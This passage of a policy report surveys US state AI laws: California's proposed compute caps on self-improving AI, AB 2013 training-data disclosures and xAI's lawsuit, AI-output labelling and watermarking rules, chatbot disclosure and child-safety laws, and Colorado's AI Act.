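The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects favourable reactions. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, welcomed mandatory evaluators inside companies and state authority to require corrective action. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits, noted that a company could count as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. This would include well-funded startups that sell very little.

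Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the proposal leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. This decision could determine whether verifiers are independent in practice. A developer that chooses its own verifier, as in Illinois, can replace it after a harsh report. If the state assigns verifiers and collects a fee from all large developers, no single company can punish a verifier by withdrawing its business.

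Some supporters of SB 53's general approach also wanted fuller reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the recommendations, Singer and colleagues expected incidents of this kind to become more frequent and more serious. They wanted California to ensure that the government receives enough information about such incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that test models.

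### The December "speed limits" bill

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point" and promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Legislators introduced their first bills before he took office.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* associated Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act with "speed limits". Becker's office dates his video announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, to 4 December, but he formally introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the 2027–28 session. Its sponsors are Attorney General Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, sponsors promote a bill from outside the legislature. Bonta is campaigning for this stricter law while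 he investigates OpenAI under the current one.

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill that would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the computing power used to build more capable systems. Cal OES could set limits, delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. Before acting, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

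Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the cap as a limit on the share of computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement, which Cal OES would adjust every quarter. It says the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs. A cap set as a share, rather than a fixed amount, would let a company use more computing power for this work as it buys more chips. With a 20% limit, a company with 1 million chips could use 200,000 of them. If it bought another million, it could use 400,000, and Cal OES would have to halve the limit to 10% to keep the total at 200,000.

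The categories would also be difficult to enforce. A training run that makes a model better at finding security flaws could count as either reducing risk or increasing capability, and a company near its cap would prefer to call it risk reduction. Verifiers would need to understand each project's purpose as well as count chips. Cal OES, which mostly receives reports under SB 53, would become a regulator of how fast companies develop AI.

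Legislators made other proposals at the same time. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) covers a bill to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

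The legislature does not start work on these bills in earnest until 4 January 2027. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily not bind developers until 2028. An urgency clause could make it take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

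## California's AB 2013 and the disclosure of training data

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of public generative AI systems, from two-person startups to OpenAI, to post a summary of their training data. The summaries from the leading developers are mostly vague. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has nevertheless asked the federal courts to block the law, and its arguments could affect other AI disclosure laws.

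### Systems covered and exempt

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether or not they pay. The developer must post its documentation before it makes a system available, and again before each substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works, including through retraining or fine-tuning.

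Under AB 2013, a company that fine-tunes another company's model for public use is also a developer. Suppose a startup fine-tunes an open model on 50,000 legal letters. The statute requires documentation of "the data used by the developer", which suggests that the startup must describe the letters but not the original model's training data. However, the documentation must include a summary of the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the original training data too.

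AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal body. It also doesn't cover tools that a company shares only with its affiliates, because the public doesn't use them.

An earlier version of AB 2013 covered every kind of AI. A coalition that included TechNet objected that this would cover even simple statistical models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The coalition wanted disclosure only for high-risk systems. Legislators instead limited the bill to generative AI, regardless of risk.

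### What a summary must contain

The statute lists twelve items, some of which belong together:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types;
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
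- whether they include personal information, or consumer data about groups with identities removed;
- whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why;
- when the data were collected, whether collection continues, and when the developer first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data.

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets but doesn't define the phrase. For news articles, a developer could write "publicly available text", "articles from 40 publishers" or the publishers' names. All three are summaries, but only the last would let a newspaper know whether its work was involved. The statute's list of what the summary must cover is also open-ended, because it is introduced with "including, but not limited to".

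Legislators removed some of the required detail before the bill passed. The June 2024 version required sample values from the data, a description of any cleaning, and the date the data was last used as well as first used. It also let developers of older systems rely on information reasonably available to them. The final text omits this allowance, so a company with poor records from 2022 has no express excuse for gaps in its disclosure.

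### Enforcement without a penalty clause

AB 2013 sets no fine and does not specify who enforces it. In a LawAI commentary, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets public prosecutors sue over any unlawful business practice, including a breach of a statute that has no penalty of its own. A court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

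The total penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If a developer posted no training data disclosure for ten models and each omission counted once, the maximum would be $25,000. It could be far larger if the court counted violations by user. Private parties can sue under the same law only if they lost money or property because of the violation. An artist would struggle to show that a missing web page caused such a loss.

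Sokhansanj noted that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance and started no enforcement. However, the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

### The California disclosures

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the items in order. The law firm Goodwin compared the two in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Johnston reads Anthropic's document more harshly in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* and quotes several of its answers.

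| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | Public internet, third-party providers, users who opt in |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected" | Some may be subject to others' rights |
| Personal information | May be included | "Incidentally" present |
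| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | Varies; refers readers to system cards |
| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Named datasets | None | None |

The amount of data is the easiest item to compare. OpenAI's "trillions" gives the right scale for a leading model, while Johnston argues that Anthropic's "billions" is too low by a factor of between 10,000 and a million. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a European filing, puts the text used for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. If "billions" means 5 billion, that is more than 2,000 times as much, which supports Johnston's main point, though not necessarily his upper figure. Opus 5 came out months after the California document, but one new model is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anthropic could defend "billions" as literally true, since trillions of tokens are also billions of tokens, but read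 that way the word tells the reader almost nothing about the amount of data.

Johnston found a clearer omission in Anthropic's disclosure. It referred readers to the company's system cards for the data collection period, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not give one. He also thinks a chatbot wrote the whole disclosure, because a detection tool classed it as entirely AI-generated. That would not break the law, and the missing answers matter more than who wrote the text. Johnston still thinks the disclosure may be better than those of Anthropic's peers.

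xAI posted a brief disclosure on 30 December 2025. Popular AI describes it as naming broad groups too, such as public internet data and third-party material. Whether Google met the deadline is less clear. Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026) lists it among companies that published by 1 January, while Goodwin knew of no documents beyond OpenAI's and Anthropic's in mid-January. Goodwin had apparently missed xAI's, so it may have missed Google's as well.

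Smaller companies have also responded. The writing-software company QuillBot answers questions about its data in *AI Models and Training Data*. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, published documentation for its first open model. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found "almost nothing of interest" in that documentation.

### The European template

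The European Union requires a similar summary for general-purpose models, but on a standard form with tick-boxes for six kinds of source and three size bands. The form also asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. The size bands are very wide. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 filings and found six in the top band for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. One of the six was for a model with only three billion parameters. The form is still more useful than California's open question, because a reader can see which boxes a company left blank.

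It also provides better evidence on Google and Meta. Maynard reports that Meta, OpenAI and xAI ticked all six kinds of source: public datasets, licensed data, private third-party data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six questions. All four companies chose the top size band for text, images, audio and video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document.

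Anthropic's European form is more specific than its California one. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the period in which Anthropic's own crawler collected data. A website owner can search Common Crawl's index for their pages. A match would show that Anthropic could have used the pages, but not that they passed its filters. The form also discloses that some data came from "acquired physical texts". Johnston had criticised the California document for leaving out the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

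### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and later asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement against it while the case continued. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of his order.

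California first argued that xAI had no standing, meaning no injury that would entitle it to sue. Bernal disagreed, because xAI plainly wanted to disclose no more than the limited statement it had posted the day after it sued, and the state had not ruled out taking action against it. But xAI also had to show that it was likely to win at least one of its three constitutional claims, and Bernal found that it had not.

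#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that its choice of datasets and its methods of preparing them are secrets that lose their value once rivals know them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

The company makes this claim in two forms. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026), another LawAI commentary, examines each separately. The stronger form is that the law takes the secrets outright, as if the state had seized land. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets. The more orthodox form is that the law interferes with the property so much that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court would weigh the economic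 harm, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI, when it developed the information, could reasonably have expected to keep it secret.

California responds that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. The state can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in California, and that companies are free not to do business there. Hattingh considers that argument weaker for older models, since a company cannot retroactively withdraw a system it released in 2023.

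Bernal rejected the claim at this stage because xAI had described the AI industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still offer specific evidence, which a court could keep sealed.

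A win for xAI on this claim would probably do little damage to the frontier safety laws, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let companies redact trade secrets. It would pressure legislators to add similar exemptions elsewhere. The drawback of those exemptions is that the company usually makes the first decision about what counts as a secret.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company to speak as well as its power to silence it. The outcome of a challenge often depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision allows an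 even more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It points to the exemptions for security and defence as a sign that the law treats speech differently according to its content, an argument Sokhansanj finds weak. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, and a coalition of 28 scholars and groups support the state. In Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), they compare the summary to an ingredient label and ask for the *Zauderer* test.

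Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that the disclosures are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He did not believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use them. But he thought the evidence was too thin to settle whether the law went further than necessary. He accepted that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction required a likelihood.

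The parties also dispute whether the law is about bias, which would make its subject politically controversial. xAI quoted a complaint about training data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the Senate committee's analysis also said that transparency helps to identify bias, and California argues on appeal that the summaries help people do so. But a list of data sources is factual even if people use it to look for bias.

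xAI's claim matters most for its effect on other laws. Sokhansanj warns that its reasoning could threaten SB 53 and RAISE, along with disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. Even a win for California might not fully protect the safety laws, because Bernal's reasoning depends on customers who compare products, and a framework on catastrophic risk is less obviously written for customers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they handle subjects such as hate speech. The court did not regard those reports as commercial speech. A court might see a company's judgements about catastrophic risk as closer to those reports than to an ingredient label.

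#### Vagueness

xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too unclear to follow. The statute defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports the company's example: a developer can't tell whether "the Internet" is an adequate source, or whether it must name the Library of Congress.

Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty, and that a list can give fair warning without being complete. He did not decide whether a developer must cover third-party systems built into its product, because xAI had not said that it uses any.

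A ruling that the law is too vague might not help xAI for long, because it would be the easiest of xAI's possible wins for legislators to repair. They could define the terms, and a clearer law could require developers to name sources such as the Library of Congress. xAI's main defence would then be its trade-secret claim. Meanwhile, the more California's lawyers argue in court that general descriptions are enough, the harder it will be for the state to penalise OpenAI for giving one.

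#### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Among those filing briefs for the state was a free-speech organisation, whose argument for transparency appears in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The court heard the case on 18 November 2026, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

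Popular AI reports that the appeals court had published no decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so a ruling for California would leave the constitutional claims to be decided later. Simpson (2026) notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act in April.

### The dispute over detail

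The published summaries give little support for Davis+Gilbert's prediction that the law would make it easier to tell whether AI systems infringe anyone's rights. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" would be true of nearly any large collection of web pages.

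Copyright owners have learned more from lawsuits than from AB 2013 disclosures. Johnston notes that litigation exposed Anthropic's downloads of pirated books, which its California disclosure does not mention. But litigation is expensive and can produce doubtful answers. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

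Researchers want different information. Hattingh explains that knowing the data sources can help them judge whether someone could have planted harmful material in the training data, or whether the data included the questions on a test. For the second purpose, researchers need to know which test collections the developer included or removed, which they can't learn from a description such as "publicly available data". Johnston would also have liked the law to cover dangerous material, such as information on biological weapons, and the steps companies take to filter it.

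Developers reply that detailed disclosures help their rivals. In Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI calls the law "a roadmap" for competitors, and in the appeal it argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. This argument is plausible for an unusual dataset that a company found or paid for, but much less so for broad categories of data that every leading developer uses.

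xAI's own conduct weakens the argument further. In August 2026, shortly before it filed its last brief in the appeal, the company, now called SpacexAI, updated its European form. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) discloses posts from the social network X, anonymised records of how people work in the coding tool Cursor, and crawling from January 2024 to June 2026. It also names Grok 4.3 as a source of synthetic data. xAI can answer that the European form protects trade secrets and that it chose what to reveal. But the filing shows that it can publish a partial account of its sources without evident ruin.

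### Proposals for lists of individual works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as amended that February, would have let copyright owners sue if they did not receive a list of their works used in training. They could have recovered $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. An author with 12 books could have recovered at least $12,000 if each book counted as one violation, so the bill would have given developers a much stronger incentive to disclose than AB 2013 does.

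Such a duty would be costly for developers, who would have to match claims against trillions of tokens that include copies, excerpts and unlabelled text. The bill did not become law in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that in December OpenAI's copyright counsel urged legislators not to make developers tell owners whether their works were in the training data. He pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Such agreements help publishers large enough to negotiate them, but an independent illustrator still has no practical way to find out whether a developer used her work.

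## Laws that require AI output and chatbots to be identified

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put hidden marks in the images, audio and video that their systems produce. Utah, California and other states require businesses to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

### California's AI Transparency Act

The act began as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), which covered developers of public systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the duties began on that date. Eight weeks later, Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote most of these duties with immediate effect, so older guides to the act are out of date on some basic points.

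| Subject | SB 942, from 2 August 2026 | SB 1000, from 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers with over 1 million monthly users | Any developer of a generative AI system open to the public in California |
| Checking tool | Free tool of the developer's own | Free tool, which may be a third party's |
| Visible label | Developer must offer users the option | No duty |
| Hidden label | Names of developer and system, version, time, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
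| Licensee disables the label | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | End the licence or send a formal notice within 72 hours |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | The same |

Neither version requires developers to label text, such as an essay or a fake news article. *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that watermarking standards are much less clear for text than for images.

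The checking tool only has to recognise the developer's own output. Anyone can upload a file or paste a link, and the tool reports any information it finds about the file's origin. A negative result from Google's tool would not show that a picture is real, because another company's system could have made it.

Without the million-user threshold, a startup whose image generator has 500 users now has the same labelling duties as Google, though it can send users to a qualifying outside tool instead of building its own. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment. The exemption used to cover television, streaming, film and video games, but now covers only games without user-generated content.

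The most disputed change was the removal of the visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both bills, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from. The loss is probably smaller than it seems, because SB 942 let users choose whether to add a label, and someone making a fake to deceive people would be unlikely to add one.

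Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of their own speech. A label could present their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for developers that falsely claim the exemption.

#### Licensees and penalties

A developer that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the act. According to the text of SB 1000 on CalMatters (2026), a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the labelling function has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back, so up to a week can pass between the developer's discovery and the licensee's deadline. If the licensee does not report back, the developer must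 inform the attorney general.

Developers do not have to monitor their licensees. This suits companies that release open-weight models, since they can't identify most of the people who download them. It also leaves a large gap, because the code for some open image models adds watermarks in a separate step, which users can delete.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private individuals cannot. If a court treats a missing tool as one continuing violation, the penalty comes to about $1.8 million a year. A large developer with no tool for the 59 days before SB 1000 could owe $295,000, which is little for a company of that size. *California’s AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported gaps in compliance in mid-August.

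### How hidden labels work

Developers identify AI output mainly with signed metadata, which is a record attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in the image or sound itself.

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. When a system generates an image, its software writes a record of which tool made the image and when. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the image data changes, and signs the record and the hash with the company's private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate and recompute the hash. If both match, the named company signed the record and nobody has altered the image since, but this doesn't show that the picture is truthful.

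Google's SynthID is a watermark. One neural network makes changes across the whole image that are too small for people to notice, and another looks for those changes. A watermark can hold much less information than metadata, but the California act lets a label link to a web page with the full details, so the watermark only needs to hold a short identifier.

Suppose someone generates a picture of a flooded street in Sacramento and the developer applies both techniques.

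| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shares the original file | Intact | Detectable |
| A website compresses it | Often deleted, or no longer matches | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | Usually survives |
| Someone crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor can sign a new record linked to the old one | Usually survives, unless little of the picture is left |
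| Someone redraws it with another AI model | Lost or replaced | Often destroyed |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that screenshots, compression and editing programs remove watermarks fairly easily. This is true of metadata and simple watermarks, but it understates the durability of systems such as SynthID, which Google designed to survive ordinary edits.

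Watermark detection is probabilistic. With a simplified watermark of 100 hidden bits, an unmarked photograph would match about 50 by chance. If the compressed flood picture still matches 80, the chance that an unmarked photograph would match at least as many is below one in a billion. But if heavy editing reduces the matches to 58, a tool that accepted that number would wrongly flag about 7% of unmarked photographs, so a well-designed tool would report no watermark.

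Deliberate attacks remove watermarks much more effectively than ordinary edits do. Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo built a tool called UnMarker that removes watermarks without knowing how they work. In results published in 2025, it cut the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. The act requires labels to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as that is technically feasible. Developers could cite such results to defend a watermark that an expert can erase.

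People can also forge a label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes feeding a genuine photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A politician caught on camera could do this to make real evidence look fake. The new requirement to state whether a system created or altered the content helps only a little, because "altered" could mean anything from removing a lamp post to adding a new face.

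### What companies ship and what viewers see

OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its generated images since 2024. Google puts SynthID watermarks in its images and video, and since November 2025 people have been able to upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. Smaller companies have done less. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

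The European Union's labelling rules may push more developers to comply. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's act in a statement published with the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (the act actually took effect on August 2). A developer can therefore probably use much the same labels in both places.

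A hidden label is of little use unless something displays it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) addresses this in stages:

- From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must detect and display information about origin, and must not knowingly strip it.
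- From the same date, sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add hidden labels.
- Cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in California from 2028 must label genuine recordings by default, as far as is feasible.

The rule for hosting sites partly closes the gap for open models, but the clause that counts penalties by the day does not cover these sites.

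Legislators revised the platform duties in September 2026. Under AB 2713, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a platform can ignore origin data that neither follows nor works with a widely adopted specification. This is reasonable because a platform can't read every company's private watermark, but it weakens the system where watermarks are most useful. A screenshot of the flood picture has no C2PA metadata, and if only a private detector can read its watermark, the platform may have no duty to look for it.

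### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels affect readers' judgement, though not always as legislators intend. In Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), about 5,000 people in the US and Britain rated news headlines. They rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was only about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline "false".

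A label may also change what people think about a message's author without making the message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI wrote them did not significantly change this effect. Both experiments used text, which California's act does not cover. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar limit for video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), where a fake confession influenced many viewers who had been told, and believed, that it was fake.

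Some evidence also supports Becker's worry about unlabelled content. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Hidden labels will have the same problem once platforms start displaying them in 2027, because many AI images will still have no readable label. Hidden labels may be more useful to journalists and investigators, who can check a suspicious file themselves, than to someone scrolling through a feed.

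### Utah's disclosure law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, was an early state law on when people must be told they are dealing with generative AI. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to disclose their use of it at the start of an interaction. Other businesses had to answer truthfully if a customer asked.

Utah legislators narrowed both duties in 2025. Professionals now have to volunteer that they are using AI only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve collecting health data or giving personal advice on medical, legal or financial decisions. Other businesses have to disclose it only if a customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are talking to AI. A dentist no longer has to volunteer that a scheduling bot is AI, but still has to do so for a bot that collects symptoms and recommends treatment. A business is also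 protected from penalties if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of a conversation and throughout. A separate 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

Businesses have a reason to resist early disclosure. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a bot. People are more used to AI now, so the effect today may be smaller. The result still shows that disclosure can change what people do, and suggests that a duty to disclose only when asked would lose much of that effect.

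### Companion chatbots and the veto of AB 1064

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

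On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the aim but wrote that the bill might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His reading is plausible because a chatbot can produce almost any sentence, so no developer can show that it will never produce a harmful one. Supporters could reply that a company should not offer children a product it cannot make safe.

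In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which takes a middle course. The bill is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. From July 2027, operators must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, switch off its long-term memory by default and undergo independent audits. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) also reports default limits for children of one hour at a time and two hours a day. An injured child or a parent can sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that this is unusual among the session's AI and privacy bills.

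Legislators softened SB 1119 before passing it. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters (2026), an earlier version required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and required every audit report to go to the attorney general. The final law drops that general duty, and the attorney general must have cause to request a report. The law may also leave a gap in protection, because it repeals SB 243's rules for known minors and takes effect in January 2027, but most of the replacement rules start six months later.

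Colorado's 2026 chatbot law goes further by requiring any public conversational AI service to estimate users' ages. Based on draft Colorado rules, Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states. In many other states, the protections for minors apply only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Federal preemption proposals have often included promises to spare child-safety laws, so Congress may be less likely to preempt these rules than the labelling act.

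### Which duties fall on the developer

California's labelling act mainly regulates whoever builds a system, while the chatbot laws regulate whoever offers a chatbot to the public. If a startup builds a companion app on a model it rents from a large developer, the startup must handle age checks, crisis protocols and audits. The developer has those duties only for chatbots it offers to the public itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If the app also generates pictures, the developer must supply hidden labels and the startup must not disable them.

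The boundary is less clear when the startup combines several models or fine-tunes one. It may then have "produced" its own system, and without the million-user threshold it would have the labelling duties too. TechNet wanted an exemption for systems supplied to other businesses, because a developer may not know or control what its customers generate. SB 1000 has no such exemption. Under the chatbot laws, an operator preparing a child-safety assessment may ask the developer how the underlying model responds to a suicidal teenager.

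## Colorado's AI Act, passed, delayed and rewritten

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, went beyond disclosure and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions about people. Legislators delayed the act in 2025, and in May 2026 they passed a replacement that drops this duty. Virginia and Texas had already decided against similar bills.

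### What the 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" meant a company could be responsible for discrimination it had not intended. For example, a hiring tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment might reject more women than men, even if it has no data on their sex.

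The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome, so a loan recommendation could count even if a loan officer was free to reject it.

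Developers had to give deployers documentation on the types of training data, the system's known limits, how they had tested it for discrimination and how to monitor it. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer found that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

The Act required more of deployers, who had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and notify people before using it to make decisions about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision could ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

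A company that took all the specified steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption in court. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes the developer's duty of care as the first of its kind in any state law.

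### When a model's maker counted as a developer

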